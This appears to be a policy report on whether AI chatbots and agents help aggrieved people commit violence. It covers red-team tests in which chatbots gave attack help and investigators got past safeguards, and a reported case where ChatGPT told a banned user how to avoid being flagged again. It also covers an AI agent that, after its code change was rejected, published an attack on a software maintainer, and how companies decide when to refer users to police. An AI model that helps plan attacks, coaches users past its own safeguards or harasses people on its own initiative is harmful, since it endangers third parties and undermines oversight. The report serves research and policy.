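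AI creates grudges most directly through the harm that people do with it. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which showed that the abuse could isolate victims and break down their social lives. The interviews are good evidence that victims suffered, but not that they wanted revenge. In Su and colleagues' 2013 survey of Chinese pupils, 22.7% of those frequently bullied online reported thoughts of murder, compared with 9.9% of all pupils. The bullying may not have caused the thoughts, since many victims also bully others. But if it did, agents that made harassment easier would also give more people a reason to retaliate.

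AI could also cause resentment by taking people's jobs or refusing them a benefit, but the evidence that this leads to violence is much weaker. The Zurich researchers linked violent fantasies to mistreatment by other people, not to misfortunes without a culprit. A worker who loses his job to software may have nobody in particular to hate, though he could still blame an executive or a politician.

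Two attacks in April 2026 suggest that some people do this. Prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the federal complaint, he then went to the company's headquarters and told security staff he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

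Two attacks are far too few to show that AI is making violence more common. Kaczynski sent bombs to computer scientists decades before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and some of the people who now attack AI companies might otherwise have found another cause.

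## What have AI systems done when users wanted to hurt someone?

So far, this report has mostly assumed that the employee with a grudge has an AI agent that does whatever he asks. Real AI systems sometimes refuse, which leaves in place some obstacles that an obedient agent would remove. Researchers have tested how reliably AI systems refuse by posing as people planning an attack. Chat logs and court documents show what happened when some users really meant to hurt someone.

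### Ten chatbots and a pretend attacker

In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In each conversation, they sent two messages that hinted at a violent motive, then two that asked for practical help. In one, the user complained about bullies and asked about famous school shooters, then asked for a map of a particular school and where to buy a gun.

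Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot. About 75% of the responses gave practical help.

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each helped in more than half |
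| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 68% (49 of 72) |

Snapchat's My AI is built on ChatGPT but refused more often than ChatGPT did. The difference may come from instructions or filters that Snapchat added, which a company can change without training a new model.

Chatbots discouraged violence even less often than they refused to help with it. Claude discouraged it in 76% of its responses, but the average for all ten chatbots was 12%, which implies that the other nine averaged about 5%. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

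OpenAI and Google responded that they had introduced new models since the study. The percentages may therefore be out of date, but introducing new models does not excuse the performance of those the public was using in late 2025.

Much of the help the chatbots gave in the study was information that anyone can find, such as a map of a school. The researchers tested whether a chatbot would connect a request for a map with the threatening remarks before it. They did not test whether the answer would have made an attack easier than a search engine would have. They also don't seem to have included users who were angry but harmless. If so, a chatbot that refused every request from an angry user would have got a perfect score.

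A real attacker may also hide his motive. In March 2026, Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, asked ChatGPT about rifle maintenance without saying why, and it gave him detailed advice. In April he added an ambiguous remark about how he planned to use the gun. ChatGPT answered again and encouraged him. Sports shooters ask similar questions, so a system that refused to answer them all would mostly turn away people who meant no harm.

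### Users who keep trying

In April 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each chatbot to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators were more persistent than the pretend teenagers, who followed a script and did not argue when a chatbot refused.

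According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, every system's safeguards responded in some way, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each system produced a plan in under 12 hours. The investigators judged the plans feasible after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

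ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each system only once and did not disclose which system produced which plan, so the test can't rank the four systems or show how often such attempts succeed. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed in about one of every 16 such tests. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

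GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. The systems contributed by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. That would save a lot of effort, but the four tests don't measure how much, because they didn't include anyone trying to do the same work without AI.

A suspended account was also only an inconvenience to the investigators, whereas a real attacker might worry that the company had called the police. Like other obstacles, a refusal is more likely to stop someone in a brief rage than someone who has planned revenge for weeks.

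### Agents and innocent-looking steps

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of what AI systems would do, whereas the previous two tests measured what they would write. It gave AI models simulated tools and 110 harmful tasks, in categories that included fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the requests, GPT-4o about half and Mistral Large 2 almost none. When the researchers added a standard text designed to defeat safeguards, Claude's refusal rate fell to about 17% and GPT-4o's to about 14%.

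*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that use a web browser. It paired 250 harmful tasks with 250 harmless ones on copies of ordinary websites, and an agent running on GPT-4o completed about 35% of the harmful tasks. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's agents refuse. Completion rates also don't distinguish agents that refused a harmful task from agents that got stuck on it. As agents become more capable, fewer will get stuck, so preventing harm will depend more on refusals.

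An agent's task can be harder to judge than a chatbot's answer because it may consist of many steps that are harmless on their own. Suppose the employee gives an agent these jobs one at a time.

| Job | Innocent purpose | The employee's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Find out where the manager used to work | Preparing for a meeting | Finding people who dislike him |
| List the company's main clients | Sales | Choosing who will receive an accusation |
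| Write a complaint about bullying | Reporting real bullying | Inventing an offence |
| Send messages over several weeks | Following up on the complaint | Wearing the manager down |

The third job is wrong only because the offence is invented, and the agent can't know what happened in the office. If it refused to help with complaints about managers, it would fail people whose managers really do bully them.

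The employee could also spread the jobs over several conversations or use a different company's agent for each, so that no system receives them all. If he gives one agent the whole task, it will have more information for judging his intent than a chatbot that gets a single question. But it may not recognise the pattern until it has already sent ten messages, whereas a chatbot that misjudges a user produces text he may never use.

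### The cost of refusing angry people

Companies could avoid some of these mistakes by making their systems refuse anyone who expresses violent anger, but the systems would then also refuse many people who would never kill anyone. About a quarter of the 17-year-old boys in the Zurich study had recently imagined killing someone, and very few of them would have gone on to do it.

Some users would lose the chance to calm down by talking to an AI system, which may have helped the angry workers in Li and Shih's study. Others would learn to leave out their feelings and ask only the practical question, so the system would not get the kind of clue that the pretend teenagers gave in their first two messages. Someone who says she could kill her violent husband may also need advice on how to leave him safely.

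A better response is to refuse the practical request but keep talking about the anger. In one test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude declined to help a user buy a weapon, explained which of his earlier questions were concerning and gave him details of crisis services. The user may not accept the help, but he knows of somewhere to turn other than another chatbot.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

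On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

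Van Rootselaar had shown warning signs for years. Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalisation and drug abuse, and spent a lot of time online with violent and extremist material. She had left school several years before the attack. In 2023, police went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they also took guns from the home. The guns were later returned, but the authorities say she used different ones in the attack.

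In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT account for extensive descriptions of gun violence. Its user later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. Some employees had wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. They banned the account instead. The Wall Street Journal revealed this after the attack. OpenAI then confirmed the ban and that its staff had considered contacting the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

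After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. In a letter to a Canadian minister, described by CP24 (2026), OpenAI said she had somehow evaded its system for keeping out banned users. The company discovered the second account only after the police named her.

In September 2026, Follman published the first detailed report on the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the report, when she told ChatGPT she had been banned, it explained why and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got round the refusals by trying again. Her two ChatGPT accounts contained discussions of guns and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about earlier shootings.

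These details are plausible but not yet firmly established. Follman says he reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoke to several people who knew about it (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). His article does not describe its sources (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. In early December, a California judge ordered the release of the conversations, so other people should be able to check what he reported (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

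OpenAI contacted the police two days after the attack. The British Columbia government says the company had met provincial officials the day before it contacted the police and had not mentioned the account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for not alerting the police. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, counts 37 lawsuits by affected families and one by the province. The company admits the ban, the decision not to call the police and the second account, but the plaintiffs' claim that it could have prevented the attack is an allegation.

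### What did ChatGPT add at Tumbler Ridge?

Van Rootselaar could have read about guns and earlier attacks through a search engine, but it would not have written new violent scenarios to her specifications or replied to her fantasies for months. If Follman's account is right, ChatGPT also helped her get around the safeguards meant to stop her. That would be its clearest contribution, because it directly weakened a barrier.

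It is much less clear whether she would have attacked without ChatGPT. She was already fascinated by violence, and she had guns, which ChatGPT could not give her. The conversations could have strengthened her intention or mostly recorded one she already had. The logs may show which ideas came from her and which from ChatGPT, but not what she would have done without it.

We also can't tell whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police already knew her and had previously taken guns from the home, without lasting effect. But they apparently did not know what she was writing to ChatGPT, and OpenAI probably did not know about the fire or her time in hospital. Someone who knew all of this might have been more worried than the police or OpenAI were. But the attack was nearly eight months away, so officers who visited in June might have found no sign of a plan.

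### Other attacks

The evidence from the Florida State University shooting of April 2025 is more direct because the local television station WCTV obtained the accused gunman's chat logs from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, he had talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court. A few minutes before the shooting, which killed two people and injured six, he asked how to operate his gun, and ChatGPT answered.

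A manual, a video or a search engine could have told him the same thing, though perhaps not as quickly. Speed may have mattered, because a person who has to stop and look for an answer might be interrupted or lose his nerve. The logs don't show whether either would have happened to him. If ChatGPT still had access to his earlier messages when he asked his last question, it missed a chance to connect them with that question.

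In January 2025, a suicidal army veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid surveillance. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him only information that was already public and had warned him against illegal acts. The warnings evidently did not stop him. If the information was already public, ChatGPT may have saved him time without giving him any new ability.

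A boy in Finland used a chatbot for much longer, making hundreds of queries over nearly four months before he stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025. Security Management, citing an analysis by extremism researchers, reports that he used it to refine his plan and a manifesto. A search engine can't edit a manifesto, so the chatbot probably saved him some work. But a knife attack takes little skill, and four months of preparation suggests he was already persistent.

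These three attackers and Van Rootselaar all used chatbots, but none of them seems to have had an AI agent that carried out part of the attack. We can therefore learn from these cases about AI help with thinking and planning, but almost nothing about what happens when an agent takes over the later steps.

### Stalking, delusions and workplace grudges

A Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking 11 women and threatening them with violence. According to court documents, he relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. His plea doesn't establish how much ChatGPT influenced him. If it did contribute, it was by agreeing with him, which a search engine can't do in the same way. He might also have found people online to agree with him, as stalkers could before chatbots.

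Two lawsuits allege that a chatbot helped create the danger. In Connecticut, a man killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. The suit claims that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs, including that she had tried to poison him. The other suit alleges that Google's Gemini sent a delusional man in Florida on armed "missions", one of which nearly became an attack near Miami's airport, and encouraged his suicide. Google replied that its safeguards generally work well but that AI models are not perfect.

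If these claims are true, the main problem was that the men came to believe in threats or missions that did not exist and the chatbots reinforced those beliefs, rather than that AI made it easier to act on a grudge. In that case, refusing practical requests would not have been enough, because the harm would have come from the rest of the conversation. But delusions can develop without AI, and each lawsuit presents only one side's version.

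The cases most like the employee's are the hardest to check. A threat assessor described to Mother Jones half a dozen recent cases that involved chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at work. Such investigations are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the chatbot supplied a plan, encouraged the grudge or did neither.

### An agent that attacked a critic

In at least one well-known case, an AI agent harassed a named person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change that an AI agent had submitted. As Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then looked into his background and published a blog post attacking his character and motives.

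Someone who claimed to run the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. They said they had not asked for the post or read it before the agent published it, but had given the agent standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. No human is publicly known to have asked for the attack, but the only evidence that none did comes from this person, who has an obvious reason to deny responsibility.

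The agent did far more than a search engine would have. It found the material, wrote the post and published it, apparently without anyone having to be angry enough to do the work. If the operator was honest, none of the internal barriers to acting on a grudge applied, because nobody had a grudge against Shambaugh. If the operator was lying, the case shows how easily someone can order an attack and then blame the agent.

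The case shows that an agent can carry out a small campaign against a real person from start to finish, which was only an assumption in earlier sections. The post insulted Shambaugh but did not physically hurt him, and one case is not enough to estimate how often agents do this.

### Why the cases cannot show that violence has increased

As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used them too, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Engadget cites a survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one. If young attackers are like other teenagers, about the same share of them would have used one anyway. Not all of them would have used it to plan an attack, though people tend to plan with the tools they already use.

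A growing list of cases linked to AI can be misleading. Suppose a country has 100 attackers in one year, and 10% of them use a chatbot. A few years later it has 90 attackers, and 60% use one. The number of attackers who used a chatbot has risen from 10 to 54, while the total number of attackers has fallen by a tenth.

Investigators also find chatbot use more easily than many other influences, because a chat log records a person's exact questions and their times, while a conversation with a friend usually leaves no record. Journalists and lawyers have good reason to look for such logs now that the subject is in the news. A threat assessor told Mother Jones that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences.

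Other gaps in the record could hide a real increase. Police may never examine a suspect's chats, or may find no record of them if he used an open-weight model. There is also no list of people who gave up on an attack after a chatbot refused to help, or who calmed down after talking to one, so we can't compare the number of attacks AI helped with to the number it prevented.

Even a reliable count of attackers would miss some of the possible harm, because AI could help the same number of attackers plan more carefully and kill more people. The known cases don't show whether this has happened, since nobody knows how many people Van Rootselaar or the Florida gunman would have killed without ChatGPT.

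## When should an AI company suspend a user or tell the police?

A company can suspend a dangerous user, which stops its system from helping them, or refer the user to the police, who can visit, search or arrest. OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker nearly eight months before she killed anyone, but did not refer her to the police. An unnecessary referral can do more harm than the unnecessary loss of an account, because it can send armed officers to the home of someone who was only angry.

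### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published eleven weeks after the attack, describes how the company handles violent conversations. Suppose the employee with a grudge tells ChatGPT about his manager.

1. Automated systems scan what he writes and how he uses the service. They might flag him for writing "I could kill him".
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged message in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern in his earlier behaviour. If he was only describing a bad day, the reviewer should dismiss the flag.
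3. If he has broken the rules seriously enough, for example by asking for help with an attack, OpenAI closes his account. It may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, investigators examine the case in more depth and rate the risk against set criteria. Only a small share of cases get this far.
5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

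The last threshold is almost word for word the one OpenAI's leaders applied to the Tumbler Ridge attacker in 2025. But the company now calls its criteria flexible, and may refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. This is an improvement, because people often plan attacks months ahead, and a company that took "imminent" literally would wait until there was little time left to stop them.

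Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's conversations, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that could be misused. This might have changed ChatGPT's answer to the Florida State University gunman's last question, but OpenAI has not defined the warning signs.

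Parents can act on some warnings without the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI also disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It did not say which countries were involved, what kinds of threat it reported, how many arrests followed or how many referrals it had made in any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI promises a fuller report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these details.

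Two hundred referrals is a small number for a service of this size. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. Governments also ask OpenAI for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 766 ordinary requests in the first half of 2026, but only 28 emergency requests, or 14 a quarter. OpenAI therefore seems to contact the authorities in emergencies far more often than they contact it.

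### Rules at other companies

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is broader than OpenAI's threshold, since it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But we can't conclude that Anthropic refers users more readily, because the policy doesn't specify when it will use this permission.

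Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told CKOM that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. Whether a message leads to a police visit could therefore depend on which chatbot the employee sent it to.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning an attack. An automated detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 990 planners and miss ten. It would also flag about a million other people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning an attack.

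Almost no users are planning an attack, and this low base rate means that even a very accurate detector mostly flags harmless people. The assumed accuracy is also generous, since the Swiss questionnaire on violent thoughts identified only a little over 70% of violent young people.

Human review and narrower criteria can remove most false alarms, but they also remove some planners. The table uses invented percentages and assumes that reviewers forward 90% of the planners they see and 1% of the others. Among those forwarded, it assumes that 40% of the planners and 0.5% of the others have written something that meets the threshold for calling the police.

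| Stage | Planners left | Other users left | Planners missed so far | Share of those left who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Human review | 891 | About 10,000 | 109 | 8% |
| Threshold for police | 356 | About 50 | 644 | 88% |

The police would receive about 400 names, and nearly nine in ten would belong to planners. But the company would miss almost two-thirds of the planners, mostly because they did not write anything explicit enough. A careful planner who never names his target would be especially hard to catch.

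If the company instead referred everyone still flagged after human review, the police would learn of 535 more planners. They would also receive the names of about 9,950 more people who were planning nothing, or 19 for each additional planner. Many planners would never attack. If one in five did, roughly the ratio of attempts to plans that the Chinese pupils reported, the police would receive the names of about 93 people who were planning nothing for each additional attacker.

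Whether that is too many depends on what the police do. It might be reasonable to make 93 phone calls or quiet visits to prevent one killing, but not to jail 93 people for weeks.

A large AI company can afford to review a million alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 80 people working full-time for a year. If the detector raised a million new alarms every week, though, the company would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers.

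Accuracy is harder to achieve. Reviewers can quickly rule out a novelist or a student writing about a war, but many other users will have real violent thoughts. In a year, 8.7 million American adults seriously think about shooting someone. If one in 20 of them told a chatbot, reviewers would have to judge 435,000 people who meant what they wrote when they wrote it, almost none of whom would ever shoot anyone.

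### Referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and he wrote that she would be dead by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. An officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

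Officers then checked on the woman. She told them that he had kept contacting her from new phone numbers, and she had saved many of his messages. The officers arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking. He received eight years of probation, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026).

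Nobody can know whether he would have killed her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Still, this is about as strong a case for a referral as a company is likely to see. He had named a victim, a method and a deadline, and the police could confirm that he was already harassing her. Even if he would never have attacked her, the referral helped her with the harassment, which was itself a crime.

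Anthropic's referral of another Florida user is harder to judge. Constantin reports that a woman allegedly told Claude in September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. She said she used AI like a "diary". If so, she may never have expected anyone to read the threat. But a reviewer who read messages naming a target and mentioning a new gun could hardly have assumed the threat was harmless.

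Brazilian police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo cites a report that OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

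The police in the first Florida case also received only the user's side of the conversation. This seems a serious flaw, because the chatbot's replies could show that it had suggested the violent details, that both sides were writing a story, or that the user had rejected repeated attempts to calm him. OpenAI should usually include the replies when it refers someone to the police.

### When a suspension is enough

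A company can reasonably suspend users on weaker evidence than it needs to refer them to the police. It can reverse a mistaken suspension, but someone who is mistakenly arrested may lose their job even if prosecutors later drop the case. Suspension also suits harassment and impersonation, the harms that AI agents could make much easier to cause. If the employee tells an agent to send his manager 20 abusive messages, suspending his account could stop the remaining ones, even though nothing he wrote suggests that he will hurt anyone physically.

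But a suspension doesn't work if the user can get back in. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over a former boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* quotes her claim that OpenAI had restored his full access despite clear signs of danger. A California judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI lets users appeal, which is fair to people it has banned by mistake, but in a case like this a wrong decision on appeal could endanger someone else.

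Suspending a dangerous user can also make him harder to monitor, because he may move to another company's chatbot, where reviewers know nothing about his earlier conversations. Before closing an account, reviewers who think the user may be planning to kill someone should therefore decide whether to call the police, and they should not treat the suspension as a substitute for calling.

### The therapist's duty to protect

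American therapists have faced a similar dilemma since the 1970s. *Violent Fantasy, Dangerousness, and the Duty to Warn and Protect* (Gellerman and Suddath, 2005) reviews how courts have dealt with it. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman when she returned from abroad. The psychologist asked the police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff.

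Her family sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim if they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A California statute later limited the duty to cases in which a patient makes a serious threat against a victim whom the therapist can reasonably identify. The therapist can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

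The psychologist in Tarasoff had called the police, so the case weighs against the view that calling them is enough. OpenAI's published procedure provides for notifying the police but does not specifically mention warning the intended victim. A company may not know who that person is or how to reach them, but the police can usually find out. When a company refers a case to the police, it should tell them that someone needs a warning.

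Courts disagree about whether therapists have a duty to act when a patient describes a violent fantasy without saying they intend to carry it out. Gellerman and Suddath discuss eight cases, of which four suggested that a therapist might have such a duty and four limited it. In all four cases that suggested a duty, the patient had a history of violence or had already behaved in an aggressive or sexually inappropriate way.

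In one of these, a New Jersey man told his therapist about fantasies of revenge involving a neighbour's daughter. He had bought a knife and fired pellets at her family's windows, and he later shot her dead. The court let a jury decide whether the therapist should have warned her, and the jury found he had not breached any duty. In another case, a psychiatric patient who had killed a police officer told his psychologist about a fantasy of harming his wife with a gun. Six months later he attacked her with scissors. The court held that the hospital had no duty to warn her, because he had expressed no intention to harm her.

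Therapists can also be held liable for disclosing what a patient tells them. A Georgia police officer told a psychologist that he had vividly imagined killing his captain and several other people. The psychologist told the officer's superiors, who demoted him and eventually fired him. He sued, and the jury awarded him damages for breach of confidentiality. His situation resembled the employee's. He was angry with his boss, had a violent fantasy, and said he had never meant to hurt anyone.

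Gellerman and Suddath conclude that violent fantasies do not by themselves signal violence. They advise clinicians to ask how preoccupied the patient is with the fantasies and whether there is an identifiable victim. Clinicians should also consider past violence, drug use, serious mental disorder and poor impulse control.

### Does the duty fit a company?

An AI company is less able than a therapist to make this judgement. Past violence seems to have mattered a great deal to the courts, and a company usually knows about it only if the user mentions it. A therapist can arrange another appointment and watch how the patient reacts to a question. The company's reviewers have only text, and may not know whether its author is a jealous man or a crime writer.

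Scale makes the legal standard harder to apply too. A therapist is responsible for danger that he *should* have recognised. If courts applied that standard to the example above, the company could be sued over any planner it had flagged and then dismissed. The company's safest response would be to report nearly everyone it flagged, which would leave the police with thousands of names to sort through.

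However, none of this excuses a company whose staff have read the messages and concluded that somebody is in danger. By then, the company may be the only one that knows about the threat. A narrower duty could require it to tell the police when trained reviewers find a serious threat to an identifiable person or place, even if the attack doesn't seem imminent.

A company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers, so the law would also have to require some monitoring. That would mean more people reading private conversations, which is a real drawback, though OpenAI and Anthropic already do such monitoring voluntarily.

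### Lawsuits and laws

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 21 September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants money for the costs of recovery and an order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The order could affect far more people than the damages, because it would replace a rule the company wrote for itself.

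US federal law lets companies disclose user data in an emergency but does not require them to (虎嗅网, *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人*, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

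In June 2026, Canada's government proposed Bill C-34, which would regulate both social media and chatbots. According to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, chatbot companies would have to refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to suitable crisis services. They would also have to tell a new regulator their criteria for notifying the police, if any. The matching clause for social media, in the Parliament of Canada's text of the bill, would also require companies to report the number of notifications and the name of each police force.

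The words "if any" leave a large gap, since a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. In a B.C. government statement (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the bill a promising step but said it lacked the national reporting threshold the province had asked for. Laidlaw thinks Canada could pass a reporting law, but considers reporting every suspicion "just not workable", a view the false-alarm arithmetic supports.

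The bill may still change. A parliamentary committee was studying it in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that the government is willing to amend it. Publishing the number of referrals would be useful even if companies had no duty to make them, because outsiders could then compare companies. Outsiders would also need to know how many referrals were false alarms, which only the police can tell them.

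### Would people stop talking?

The case for more reporting is strongest when an attacker has confided only in a chatbot, because only the company can then report what was said. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* adds that American companies made the decisions about Tumbler Ridge alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. Companies can report on a large scale, as OpenAI did when it sent 126,597 reports about child safety to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026. But an angry sentence about a manager, unlike an image of child abuse, is not usually evidence of a crime in itself.

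On the other side, The Logic notes that chatbot conversations are much more intimate than social media posts. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know, partly because they expect no consequences. If they begin to fear a police visit, some will keep quiet, including people whom a conversation could have calmed. After the Tarasoff ruling, therapists similarly warned that patients might hide violent thoughts and miss out on treatment. Gellerman and Suddath report this worry but give no data on how often it came true.

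Suppose, for illustration, that a strict reporting rule prevents ten attacks a year but leads 100,000 people with violent thoughts to stop confiding in a chatbot. The rule would do more harm than good if more than one in 10,000 of those people committed an attack that a conversation would have prevented. Li and Shih's experiment suggests that an AI system can reduce anger at work, but it did not test whether this prevents violence, so nobody knows whether the true share is above or below that threshold.

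Publicity about referrals could also deter some people. After the arrest of the woman who had written to Claude, the sheriff warned that users are "never truly anonymous". That warning might make the employee less willing to ask an AI agent for help with revenge, but also less willing to admit that he is thinking about it. A company can reduce the second effect by publishing specific examples of what it will and won't report. He would then know that writing "I could kill him" after a bad meeting won't get him reported to the police, but that adding a plan to do it on Friday might.

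## What else could restore delay, effort and accountability?

A company can suspend a user or call the police only after it notices that he is dangerous. Other safeguards could work earlier, or without the company's help, by restoring the hesitation, effort and fear of exposure that an AI agent removes.

### Asking before the agent acts

An agent could stop and ask its user to confirm before it does something hostile to a named person, such as sending an accusation or publishing a home address. This would give the employee with a grudge some of the chances to reconsider that he loses by handing the job to an agent.

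Twitter tested a similar pause in a randomised experiment (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). It asked people to think again before they posted a tweet that looked offensive. People cancelled 9% of these tweets, revised 22% and sent the rest unchanged. Overall, they posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who saw no prompt. The effect is small, but the prompt cost almost nothing to run. Many of these people had probably just lost their temper, so the pause may do less for someone who has resented his manager for weeks.

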